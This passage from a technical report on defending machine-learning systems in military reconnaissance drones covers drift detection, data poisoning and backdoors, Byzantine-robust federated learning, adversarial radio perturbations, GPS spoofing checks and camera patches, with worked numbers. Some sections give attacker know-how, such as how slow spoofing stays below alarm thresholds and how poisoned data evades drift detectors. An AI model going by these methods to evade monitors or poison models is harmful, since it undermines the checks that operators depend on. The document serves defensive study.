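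Some harmful changes do not show up in the inputs. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. If the opponent starts guiding missiles with what used to be a search radar, the signal stays the same but the old label becomes dangerous. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar problem in banking, where fraudsters copy the profile of honest customers, so the monitored statistics look normal while the model gets worse.

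Experiments on computer networks give little evidence that drift alarms identify attacks. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a drift detector on data from connected devices during poisoning attacks. Only a very small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of an attack.

The rule probably works better on the archive than on incoming signals. Last year's recordings should not change, so any change that the provenance record does not explain deserves investigation.

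### A test for drift

A statistical test can at least show that something has changed. Transcend, a method developed for malware detectors, gives each new item a p-value. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) defines this p-value as the share of a class's training examples that are at least as unlike the rest of the class as the new item is.

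Suppose the archive has 200 recordings of a search radar with an average pulse interval of 1.0 milliseconds, and the test measures unlikeness as distance from that average. A new signal has an interval of 1.02 milliseconds. If 30 of the 200 recordings are at least 0.02 milliseconds from the average, the signal's p-value is 30/200, or 0.15. A second signal has an interval of 0.7 milliseconds. No recording is that far from the average, so its p-value is 0. Software that flags anything below 0.05 would flag only the second signal.

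The unit tests the whole class for drift by counting the flags. If the radar has not changed, about 5 per cent of new signals will fall below 0.05 by chance. That is 10 in 200, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. Thirty flags in 200 would be more than six standard deviations above that, so chance is a very poor explanation. However, the calculation assumes that the signals are independent, which is false if all 200 are extracts from one badly tuned transmitter.

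The test does not show why a signal changed, and an opponent may want its signal to fail the test. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied a system in which human analysts inspect only the most drifted files, up to 500 in most of the experiments. To get malware past that system, an attacker must fool the classifier and keep the file off the analysts' list. Some attacks that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector. But the system also adds the most drifted files to its next training set, so an attacker who wants to poison the training data benefits when a file is flagged. A decoy radar could benefit in the same way, because the Dunlin saves signals that its software marks as interesting.

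### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the unit had a detector that caught 95 per cent of planted signals and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones. If 10 of 1,000 new signals were planted, the detector would flag, on average, 9.5 of them and 49.5 of the 990 genuine signals. About 16 per cent of the 59 flagged signals would be planted.

If the unit deleted everything the detector flagged, it would throw away five genuine signals for every planted one. Analysts could instead check the 59 flagged extracts by hand, which is much less work than checking all 1,000.

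The detector's flags become less reliable when the opponent changes its equipment. Suppose 300 of the genuine signals come from radars in a new mode, and the detector flags all of them because they look unfamiliar. Of the roughly 344 signals it now flags, fewer than 3 per cent are planted. The flags are therefore least useful in the first days of a war, when the unit most needs to update its models.

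### Checks before release

Because no detector can sort the signals reliably, the unit must limit the damage from its mistakes. It can start by **quarantining** new recordings, which means keeping them out of the training set until someone has checked them. Commanders can still act on a quarantined recording, for example by routing aircraft around the radar. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that without quarantine, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone learns the right answers.

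A recording should leave quarantine only after independent confirmation. If the unit applied a second check with the same error rates to the 59 flagged signals, about 9 planted and 2.5 genuine ones would fail both checks, so 78 per cent of the signals still flagged would be planted. The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, so a second Dunlin flying past the same decoy would add very little.

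A different kind of sensor is better. L3Harris (2026) reported in April that drones in a US Army experiment had located radio emitters and combined data from several sensors. Once a unit knows where a transmitter is, it can photograph the place and look for a radar antenna. The Air Force manual lists imagery, captured equipment and public sources alongside intercepted signals, and recommends that intelligence analysts assess whether an emitter has really changed. Even so, an opponent could use a real radar to transmit a mode it never intends to use in combat, and a photograph would confirm the radar without exposing the deception.

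**Fixed regression tests** check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The unit keeps a set of trusted recordings, never trains on them, and tests every new version on them. It should compare results separately for each type of emitter. Suppose the old classifier gets 1,900 of 2,000 recordings right and the new one gets 1,910, but on one tracking radar the score drops from 95 out of 100 to 70. A rule based on the total would approve the new version. These tests cannot find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the set, and they need new recordings periodically as the opponent's equipment changes.

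In a **staged release**, only a few aircraft get the new version at first. Three of the 30 Dunlins could carry both the old and the new signal classifier, since each takes up only 2 megabytes, and log every signal for which the two give different answers. If the new version makes a serious new error on one signal in 100, and the three aircraft meet 200 signals between them in a day, the error has an 87 per cent chance of occurring at least once. Analysts still have to recognise it as an error, and an opponent can keep a backdoor hidden by not triggering it until the full release.

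**Rollback** means returning to an earlier version. If the aircraft keeps the last accepted files on board, a technician can restore them in minutes. That version may not be old enough, because a patient deceiver could have influenced several updates in a row. The provenance records help engineers find the last version that did not use the suspect recordings. Rolling back also removes data on any real radars added since then.

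### Three hours or three days

These checks take time that the unit may not have. The Air Force's targets range from hours to months:

| Kind of update | Target |
|---|---|
| Routine, 51st Fighter Wing | All affected aircraft within 120 days |
| Urgent | With flying units within 72 hours |
| Emergency | Released within 24 hours |
| Wartime goal, 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing | Under three hours |

The 24-hour and 72-hour targets start when someone validates the required change, so they exclude some of the time spent deciding whether the change is real.

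The 350th wing, which updates electronic-warfare files for the Air Force, practised meeting its three-hour goal in an exercise in January 2024. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that the wing can now update more than 30 systems within that time, whereas it used to issue updates quarterly. However, the exercise began with a request to respond to a new emitter that the planners had chosen. Aronson's account describes no attempt to pass off a fake one, so the three hours may not include much time to check whether a signal is genuine.

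A US Army official told Breaking Defense (*‘All about time’*, 2025) that the war in Ukraine had cut the expected time for reprogramming from weeks and months to hours and days. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, argues that aircraft must adapt within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats.

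To save time, the Air Force's reprogramming centres start work on a change before the intelligence assessment arrives. They also send out emergency mission data before checking that it works with the equipment used to load and test it, although they still test the change itself in a laboratory. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a newer process that uses a risk matrix to show commanders how much risk they accept by taking a file early.

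For the Dunlin, a second flight to confirm the radar might take a day, the regression tests an hour and the trial on three aircraft another day. The owner doesn't have to delay the library update for two days, because a library entry is a line that people can read and delete. The unit could add "unknown, possibly search radar, 0.7 milliseconds" within three hours and mark it as provisional. Retraining the classifier should wait for the checks, because a recording's influence on a retrained classifier is much harder to remove.

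None of these checks is fast enough for RAND's timeframe of seconds to minutes. An aircraft that has to react that quickly can use temporary measures, such as a new route or a different jamming technique, and discard them after landing unless analysts approve them.

### Sharing weight changes instead of recordings

In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own recordings and sends a server only the resulting weight changes. The server averages the changes, updates the model and returns it for another round. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

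The method suits weak links because the changes are often much smaller than the recordings. At the normal link rate, the Dunlin could send changes to all the weights of its signal classifier in 16 seconds, while one radio extract would take about a minute. At the jammed rate, though, each round would take nearly four and a half hours.

Training on the aircraft also requires labels, and the Dunlin has no analyst on board to provide them. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each participant can label its own data. One round of its training took one to four hours on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Federated learning therefore looks more practical between ground stations, where analysts can label the recordings and computers do not run on an aircraft's battery.

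It also makes quarantine harder, because the server cannot inspect recordings it never receives. A compromised aircraft can send the server arbitrary numbers. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine.

### Averaging with one hostile aircraft

Suppose ten aircraft each send a proposed change to one weight. Nine are uncompromised and send 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12, which average 0.10. The opponent controls the tenth, which sends −5.

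| Rule | Calculation | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.90 − 5) / 10 | −0.41 |
| Median | Midpoint of the fifth and sixth values | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, average the other eight | 0.0975 |

With the mean, one aircraft reverses the direction of the change, and it could do any amount of damage by sending a more extreme number. The trimmed mean prevents this because −5 and −5,000 have the same effect on it. The usual method weights each participant in proportion to the number of records it trained on, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) explains, so a hostile aircraft could gain even more influence over the mean by exaggerating its record count.

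*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) worked out how much error remains. If m participants hold n recordings each and a fraction α of them is hostile, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm).

The first term is the extra error from hostile participants, and the second is ordinary sampling error. With ten aircraft, 100 recordings each and one hostile aircraft, the terms are 0.01 and about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the hostile aircraft adds less error than the shortage of data does. The median adds a term of 1/n but needs weaker assumptions.

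*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that these rules work best when the participants have similar data, which reconnaissance aircraft often don't. Suppose only one Dunlin has recorded a new radar. It proposes a change of 0.5 to some weight, and the other nine propose 0. Both the median and the trimmed mean give 0, so the server discards the only update that reflects the new radar. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes more generally that, with uneven data, the differences between honest updates already come close to the threshold for detecting an attack.

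Robust averaging also assumes that uncompromised aircraft send correct updates. It protects the model when a minority of aircraft are compromised, but an opponent can corrupt the model without compromising any. If a decoy transmitter fools eight of ten aircraft, their updates will contain the same error, and the median of all ten will contain it too.

### Experiments with hostile participants

Li and colleagues tested a system with no central server. Its honest participants first agree on a common set of updates, then give more weight to participants whose updates are steady and resemble the others. The system tolerates hostile participants as long as they make up less than a third of the total. When ten participants learned to classify small pictures of clothes, accuracy was 89.1 per cent if all were honest and 88.6 per cent if some trained on false labels. Very uneven data did far more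 harm than the hostile participants, lowering these figures to 69.4 and 68.3 per cent.

A competing method, in which each participant combines updates only from its neighbours, fell from 63 to 55 per cent on the same uneven data, and its worst participant reached only 35 per cent. The averaging applies the drift-or-attack rule again, so a real and sudden change in an honest participant's data can lower its trust score. Li and colleagues admit this problem and leave it to future work.

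*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) tested drone collision avoidance while hostile drones sent poisoned updates and false positions. Its system, which used robust averaging, kept the collision rate at or below 6 per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for plain averaging. The system also isolated groups of drones from each other, so robust averaging may account for only part of the improvement.

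Backdoors are harder to stop. *LiBRA* (2026) found that neither the median nor the trimmed mean resisted a small pixel trigger in any configuration it tested, probably because a backdoor needs only modest changes to the weights, which are not extreme enough for these methods to remove. Li and colleagues' system kept a backdoor's success rate near zero, so scoring the participants may help where trimming fails.

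### Lost links and impostors

A jammer can make robust averaging fail by choosing which aircraft take part. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that protection depends on the hostile share of the participants connected in that round. If the opponent controls two of ten aircraft and jams six honest ones, it controls half of the four still connected. The trimmed mean then drops one value from each end, so if both hostile aircraft send very low numbers, one of those numbers stays in the average.

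*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes an experiment with this balance, using aircraft-engine data. Two of the four participants multiplied their honest updates by −10, and half of the standard robust rules failed. Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours, commonly requires at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f hostile ones, or seven if two are hostile. A server can protect itself by refusing to update the model when too few aircraft connect, but a jammer can then stop the learning altogether by blocking connections.

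Losing links at random may do little harm. *On Privacy-Preserving Image Transmission in Low-Altitude Networks* (2026) found a gap of 0.1 decibels when only some of the drones contributed in each round. Deliberate disconnection did much more damage in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026). That experiment used small computers on a wireless network in place of drones, and forced a growing share of them offline partway through ten rounds of training on CIFAR-10.

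| Computers | Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Raspberry Pis | Even | 57.0% | 49.8% |
| Ten Raspberry Pis | Uneven | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Seven Nvidia Jetsons | Even | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Seven Nvidia Jetsons | Uneven | 76.3% | 68.4% |

Uneven data made the loss larger on both kinds of computer, because a missing participant may hold most of the examples of some class. The attack took at most 60 per cent of the Jetsons offline, compared with 80 per cent of the Raspberry Pis, so computing power alone does not explain the difference between the two. Sabo and colleagues call for repeated trials with larger groups to measure how much the results vary.

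An impostor then joined using a disconnected participant's stolen credentials. The server had rejected the impostor while the real participant was online, but now accepted it without raising an alarm, and the impostor contributed two updates. The network lacked a standard protection against forced disconnection, which made disconnecting a participant easier than it should be on a military link. Impersonating one, however, takes only a stolen key and an absent aircraft. A drone unit can prevent this by suspending the credentials of any aircraft that drops out unexpectedly until the aircraft is back and a technician has inspected it.

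## False and altered sensor inputs in flight

An opponent can mislead a model even if it was trained on clean data, tested properly and loaded without tampering, because the opponent controls part of what the aircraft senses. An adversarial example is an input altered while the model is in use so that an unmodified model gives the wrong output. Unlike a backdoor, it requires no access to the training data. Spoofed satellite signals and inflatable decoy trucks cause the same kind of false report without exploiting a learned model.

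Encrypting and signing the aircraft's stored data does not prevent false or altered sensor inputs, because the antenna receives a false signal, or the camera captures a painted roof, before any file exists. Encrypting the model weights can make these attacks harder to design but cannot prevent them.

### Why a weak signal can change the answer

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, but an attacker with a copy of the model increases the error by changing only the input.

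Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 1,024 samples of a signal by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "search radar" if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can change every sample by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, which then falls by 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1. Random noise of the same power raises the total at some samples and lowers it at others, so it typically shifts the total by only √1,024 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.03. The attacker's changes therefore move the total about 32 times as far as noise of the same power. A deep network often behaves roughly like this weighted sum when the changes to its input are small.

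### The path to the antenna

In the air, the attacker's signal mixes with the one that the aircraft is trying to recognise:

r = h_s·s + h_a·δ + n, with ‖δ‖² ≤ P

Here s is the original signal, δ the attacker's addition, n the noise and r what the receiver passes to the classifier. The factors h_s and h_a describe how each path changes a signal's strength and phase (its position in the wave's cycle). P is the maximum energy of δ. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) used this model and set the limit to keep the attack energy-efficient and hard to detect. Without a limit, the attacker could jam the receiver by drowning out s.

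Many published attacks add δ directly to a stored recording, which amounts to setting h_a to 1. A real path weakens the addition and rotates its phase. A rotation of half a cycle reverses every change, so the attack on the simple classifier would raise the total instead of lowering it. At 3 gigahertz the wavelength is 10 centimetres, so a 5-centimetre change in the difference between the two path lengths is enough to cause this rotation. A Dunlin flying at 30 metres a second covers that distance in under two milliseconds.

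Timing is also difficult for the attacker. The Dunlin's receiver takes a sample every 50 nanoseconds, and a radio wave travels 15 metres in that time, so an attacker who misjudges the distance by 15 metres is off by one sample.

In Kim and colleagues' simulations, a low-power attack that ignored the path did little harm. Attacks that accounted for the path cut accuracy sharply, but one designed for a single receiver had no effect on a second receiver elsewhere. The attacks were also much less effective when the attacker had to guess the classifier's architecture.

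Later work tries to design attack signals that still work after transmission. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) reports that delay, phase shift and noise can easily defeat digital attacks on radar classifiers, and includes all three in designing its own attack. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) simulated an attack on a radio link whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks. Fading, timing errors and extra path loss weakened the attack but did not stop it.

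An attacker can avoid some of the timing problem with a universal perturbation, a single waveform that works on many different signals, though this usually takes more power than a waveform made for one signal. Owning the transmitter avoids much more of the difficulty. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to its own radar's signal s, both take the same path and arrive together, so the received signal is r = h_s·(s + δ) + n. A reconnaissance drone that listens to enemy radars is exposed to this kind of attack.

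In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) studied transmitters that alter their own signals to stop an eavesdropper from identifying them. Alterations designed against one classifier lost much of their effect when the eavesdropper used a different representation of the signal, one that showed how its frequencies changed over time. The Dunlin's owner can therefore gain some protection by using an unusual classifier and keeping its design secret.

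### Digital and over-the-air experiments

The decibel figures in the experiments below compare the added signal's power with the original signal's. At −10 decibels the added signal has a tenth of the original's power, and at −30 decibels it has a thousandth.

| Experiment | How the addition reached the model | Relative power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter identification, full knowledge | Digitally | −30 dB | Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 5.2% |
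| Transmitter identification, little knowledge | Digitally | −18 dB | 81.7% of packets misidentified |
| Drone detection, full knowledge | Digitally | −10 dB | Detection score fell from 0.90–0.98 to 0–0.08 |
| Drone detection, unknown architecture | Digitally | −10 dB | Detection score fell to 0.33–0.64 |
| Drone detection, known architectures | Over the air, 3 to 7 metres | −10 dB | 71.5–100% of target signals missed |
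| Wi-Fi activity sensing | Over the air | −4 and −3 dB | Attack succeeded more than half the time |

The first two rows come from *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Their networks identified ten low-power radio transmitters by small hardware flaws. Ordinary noise of the same power as the attack had hardly any effect. The attack needed more power to make the network name one particular transmitter. The network attributed 21.3 per cent of packets to the chosen device at −30 decibels and 71.6 per cent at −25.

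In the second row, the attacker used its own transmitters and a different network, and allowed for the time needed to detect a packet before interfering with it. This is a realistic amount of knowledge, but Ma and colleagues still added the attack to the processed data inside the computer. They had recorded the signals from stationary transmitters two metres away with a clear line of sight. The result shows that an attack can work without the victim's model, but not whether the waveform would survive real transmission to a moving aircraft.

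In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) transmitted an attack over the air against equipment that finds drones by turning radio signals into pictures and running an object detector on the pictures. They broadcast a repeating waveform, designed to work at any starting point, alongside the signal of one drone model. The five detectors missed 0.2 to 9.6 per cent of that drone's signals without the attack, and most missed nearly all of them with it. During the attack, they still found at least 81 per cent of the signals from other drones.

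These results are strong evidence that a designed waveform can work when transmitted over the air, at least in an office with idle drones at fixed distances. The attackers had also trained on all five types of detector and kept the target drone on a known channel. In the digital tests, the same approach barely affected two of the five detectors when the attackers used it to try to hide a different drone model. The figures do not support extrapolating from 7 metres to 20 kilometres.

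The last row comes from *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026). Its attack disrupted software that infers people's movements from Wi-Fi signals, while 99.7 per cent of data packets still got through at −4 decibels (40 per cent of the signal's power) and 96.3 per cent at −3 (50 per cent). An aircraft's crew similarly can't assume that a working data link means the classifier is receiving clean signals. The attack was far stronger relative to the signal than the digital ones, though the task was also different.

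### Checking satellites against inertial sensors

Satellite signals are easier to imitate than to perturb subtly. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) notes that GPS signals are weak and follow a published, predictable structure. An aircraft can check them against its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. Software adds up these measurements to predict the aircraft's position and compares it with each satellite fix.

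The usual test divides the difference between the position fix and the predicted position by its expected standard deviation, then squares the result. If the difference is 30 metres and the standard deviation is 10 metres, the result is (30/10)² = 9. When the difference is measured along one axis, genuine fixes exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so software using that limit rejects this fix.

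A threshold of 3.84 would cause too many false alarms. With one fix a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces three a minute. Raising the threshold to 10.83 reduces this to about one every 17 minutes, but the test then misses the 30-metre error. Designers can also require several failures in a row before raising an alarm, but this gives a spoofer more time.

The test depends heavily on the standard deviation. If an opponent first jams the satellite signals for several minutes, the standard deviation of the inertial prediction might grow to 100 metres. A false fix 150 metres from the predicted position then gives (150/100)² = 2.25 and passes even the stricter test. The Dunlin's 800-metre shift would pass in a single step only if the standard deviation had grown beyond 400 metres.

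Turning can also help the spoofer. *SSD* (2025) tested false signals against this kind of check and found that the same signal disturbed the position more during manoeuvres than in straight flight. The navigation software gave satellite data more weight during manoeuvres, partly because its noise settings stayed fixed.

### Slow spoofing

A spoofer can start by reporting the aircraft's correct position, then shift the reported position gradually. Each fix the aircraft accepts pulls its position estimate towards the false one, so the next prediction starts from an estimate that is already wrong.

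Suppose the software moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each fix, and the spoofer shifts the position by 1 metre a second. The disagreement settles at 5 metres, because a fifth of that is the 1 metre the spoofer adds each time. The test result is (5/10)² = 0.25, far below the threshold of 3.84. After 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes, the aircraft's estimate is 796 metres wrong. Ignoring noise, the spoofer could shift the position almost four times as fast and still stay below the threshold.

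*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a general form of this weakness. The aircraft's largest estimation error and the largest disturbance in the satellite data determine an upper bound on the disagreement. A spoofer that keeps the total below the alarm threshold will pass every individual check.

The software can look for a pattern over many fixes instead. Random errors of 10 metres average out to about 1.7 metres over 36 independent fixes, so a steady disagreement of 5 metres would stand out. The aircraft could detect the attack while its position was only about 50 metres wrong. However, real navigation software also corrects its estimates of speed and sensor bias. It may treat a steady drift as its own sensor error and correct for it, which shrinks the disagreement.

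*GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites a slowly varying spoofing method that researchers designed to evade several checks combining satellite and inertial data. A position source that the spoofer cannot influence is a better defence than these checks.

### Authentication, maps and neighbouring aircraft

Signal authentication lets a receiver check cryptographically that navigation data came from a real satellite, which stops spoofers that invent their own satellite messages. Europe's Galileo system, for example, authenticates the data in its open signal.

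Cryptographic authentication does not stop meaconing, in which a spoofer rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay. Each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. A receiver therefore also has to check arrival times, and a cheap clock may not be accurate enough. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* adds that cryptographic methods often need specialised hardware. It proposes a cheaper check that looks for unnatural similarity in signal strength, since a single spoofer sends all its signals from one direction while real satellites are spread across the sky.

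Visual navigation estimates position by comparing the camera picture with a stored map. If this estimate has a standard deviation of 20 metres and the satellite fix has one of 10 metres, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 10²), or about 22 metres, so a disagreement of 44 metres exceeds the 3.84 threshold. This works however slowly the spoofer shifts the satellite fix, because the landmarks in the picture don't move. The software must search a wide enough area of the map, however. If it searches only near the spoofed position, it may find no match or accept a similar landmark.

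The method uses computing power and storage. It fails over open water and can fail in darkness, over fresh snow or above cloud. The map becomes another file to protect. It is still probably the most useful addition for the Dunlin, since the aircraft already carries a camera and its main job is to report where things are.

Several aircraft can check for spoofing by comparing positions by radio, but a spoofer can move all their reported positions by the same amount and leave the distances between them correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes detecting such spoofing from slight differences in the delays and frequency shifts of the signals reaching separate aircraft. These differences arise because a spoofer on the ground is far closer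 than a satellite.

In that simulation, the statistical evidence of spoofing fell with the square of the spoofer's distance and rose with the fourth power of the swarm's size. The evidence was about 123 times as strong for a 300-metre swarm as for a 90-metre one, so a spoofer would have to be about 11 times farther away to escape detection by the larger swarm. A Dunlin flying alone cannot make this comparison.

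### Patterns and decoys seen by cameras

A patch works on the same principle as a radio perturbation. The attacker uses a model to design colours and shapes that push that model's output away from "truck", then prints or paints them on the truck. Distance, angle and weather, rather than a radio path, change the pattern before it reaches the target model.

Suppose the Dunlin's camera has a 30-degree field of view and produces pictures 1,920 pixels wide.

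| Distance to truck | Width covered by one pixel | Truck roof 2.5 metres wide | Painted square 10 centimetres wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 8 cm | 30 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 600 metres | 17 cm | 15 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 1,000 metres | 28 cm | 9 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

At 1,000 metres, several squares of the patch fall within one pixel and the camera records their average colour, so a finely detailed patch looks like a plain grey roof. To stay visible at that distance, each shape should be at least two pixels wide, or 56 centimetres, and only four such shapes fit across the roof. This gives the attacker much less freedom to design an effective pattern. The attacker also has to choose which distance to design for without knowing how high the next aircraft will fly.

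The viewing angle also distorts the pattern. From 30 degrees above the horizon, a flat roof appears half as long in the viewing direction as it does from directly overhead, and from 15 degrees about a quarter as long. Haze reduces contrast, rain makes paint reflect the sky, and mud covers part of the design. An attacker can allow for these changes by designing the patch on many simulated views, but a patch that must work in all of them is usually weaker in each.

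Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a patch would affect a Dunlin. A useful trial would vary height, angle and weather separately, and include an unpainted truck and one with a random pattern. The random pattern is needed to tell whether the model's errors came from the patch's design or would have occurred with any bright paint. SABER's drone exercise could provide such measurements.

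The aircraft's movement also makes the patch less effective. If the Dunlin watches a truck for 20 seconds at ten frames a second, a patch that hides it in 95 per cent of the frames leaves about ten detections, so software that reports a truck after five detections would still report it. Requiring so few detections causes more false alarms. A rock that the detector mistakes for a truck in 1 per cent of frames would be reported about one time in 20. These figures assume that errors in different frames are unrelated, but in practice errors often come in runs because successive frames look alike.

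A decoy is simpler than an adversarial patch and probably more dependable. An inflatable truck looks like a truck from every angle, and a human analyst may mistake it for one too. Training the detector to resist patches doesn't help, because the detector is correctly recognising the shape of a truck. The aircraft has to check for something the decoy lacks, such as a warm engine, movement or wheel tracks. The opponent can add a heater or drag the decoy across a field, but each addition raises its cost.

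### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack the model while training it and give each altered input its correct label. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) used this method in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* to protect a network that distinguished two radio transmitters. An attack at −3 decibels succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time before the defence and 0.3 per cent afterwards. The defended network was still 96 per cent accurate on clean signals.

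Those are excellent results, but the test used the same simple type of attack as the training, and Sagduyu and Erpek do not claim that the defence works against others. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained against one common attack, called PGD. It got only 30 and 32 per cent of signals right under the stronger versions of two attacks missing from its training. The test covered 24 modulation schemes in signals 10 decibels above the noise, and the researchers added all the attacks digitally.

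Liu and colleagues instead use a second network that tries to restore the clean signal before classification. It learns from clean signals mixed with random noise, so engineers don't have to choose which attacks to prepare for. With this network, accuracy was 60 and 61 per cent under those two attacks, but only 37 per cent under the strongest version of PGD. Liu and colleagues set the strength of PGD by limiting the change to each sample, and the strength of the other two attacks by the number of steps, so neither measure is directly comparable with the power ratios in the other experiments.

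The restoration also damages clean signals. At the setting used for the comparison, the classifier correctly identified 70 per cent of them, compared with roughly 64 per cent after adversarial training. Accuracy on clean signals was 80 per cent at a gentler setting and 38 per cent at the strongest setting tested. No setting reached 40 per cent accuracy against the strongest PGD attack. The paper describes no attack designed specifically to get through the restoring network, though an opponent with a captured copy would presumably try one.

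Adversarial training took 14.7 hours on one graphics card, while the restoring network took 1.2 hours. The US Air Force's wartime goal is to complete a whole update in three hours, and on similar hardware, adversarial training alone would take almost five times that long.

### Certified smoothing

Randomized smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a defence against known attacks. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small malicious change can't alter the tally of answers much, because the added noise is larger.

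Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, give the formula for the size of attack that the answer will withstand:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If p_A is 90 per cent and p_B is 10 per cent, these convert to 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 1.28σ. No addition with ‖δ‖ below R can change the answer. This guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, because the software estimates the shares from a limited number of copies.

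The guarantee covers only very weak attacks. A signal of 128 samples, each stored as two numbers, contains 256 values. Adding noise to all of them introduces an average energy of 256σ², but the guarantee covers only attacks with energy up to 1.28²σ², or about 1.6σ². This is less than 1 per cent of the energy of the noise that the defence adds. If that noise is 10 decibels below the signal, the limit is about −32 decibels relative to the signal. Ma and colleagues' weakest attack in the table was slightly stronger than this limit, and the attack that Gazit and colleagues transmitted was more than 100 times stronger than the limit. Smoothing may still help against stronger attacks, but without a guarantee.

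More noise extends the guarantee but makes genuine signals harder to recognise. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues try to reduce this problem with a filter. They found that clean signals in a standard dataset were concentrated at low frequencies, while two common attacks spread over a wider range. Training on filtered signals improved accuracy under those attacks by an average of 20 per cent. For one type of voice transmission, however, the filter removed more of the signal than of the attack. An opponent that knew about the filter could also concentrate its power in the frequencies that pass through.

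Running a classifier on 20 copies takes about 20 times as much computation. The Dunlin might have enough computing power to do this for its small signal classifier, but not for every frame of video.

### Refusing to decide

Smoothing also lets the classifier withhold an answer when the vote among noisy copies is too close. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled 14 of 20 noisy copies correctly and gave the other six the label the attacker wanted. If both labels were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11.5 per cent of the time. That was above the 5 per cent limit, so the classifier gave no answer. In another example, the classifier mislabelled the altered signal itself but labelled all 20 noisy copies correctly.

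In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what a classifier loses by rejecting signals. Their system scores each signal against 11 modulation schemes and rejects it if the highest score is below a limit. They set the limit so that the system rejected 10 per cent of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. In a digital test with an attack as strong as the background noise and a tenth as strong as the signal, accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher than without the defence. The gain is more convincing because they designed the attack with full knowledge of the rejection system.

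If a Dunlin correctly classified 200 genuine signals on a flight, the same limit would change 20 of those answers to "unknown". Analysts can identify these signals after landing, so the loss is reasonable for a reconnaissance drone. It would be much less acceptable for a receiver that warns a crew about missiles.

Navigation software can't reject satellite fixes for long, because the aircraft then has to rely on its inertial sensors, whose errors build up. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. By then, the error is larger than the 800-metre shift the spoofed fixes would have caused. Map matching or an airspeed sensor can slow this growth.

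### Comparing sensors

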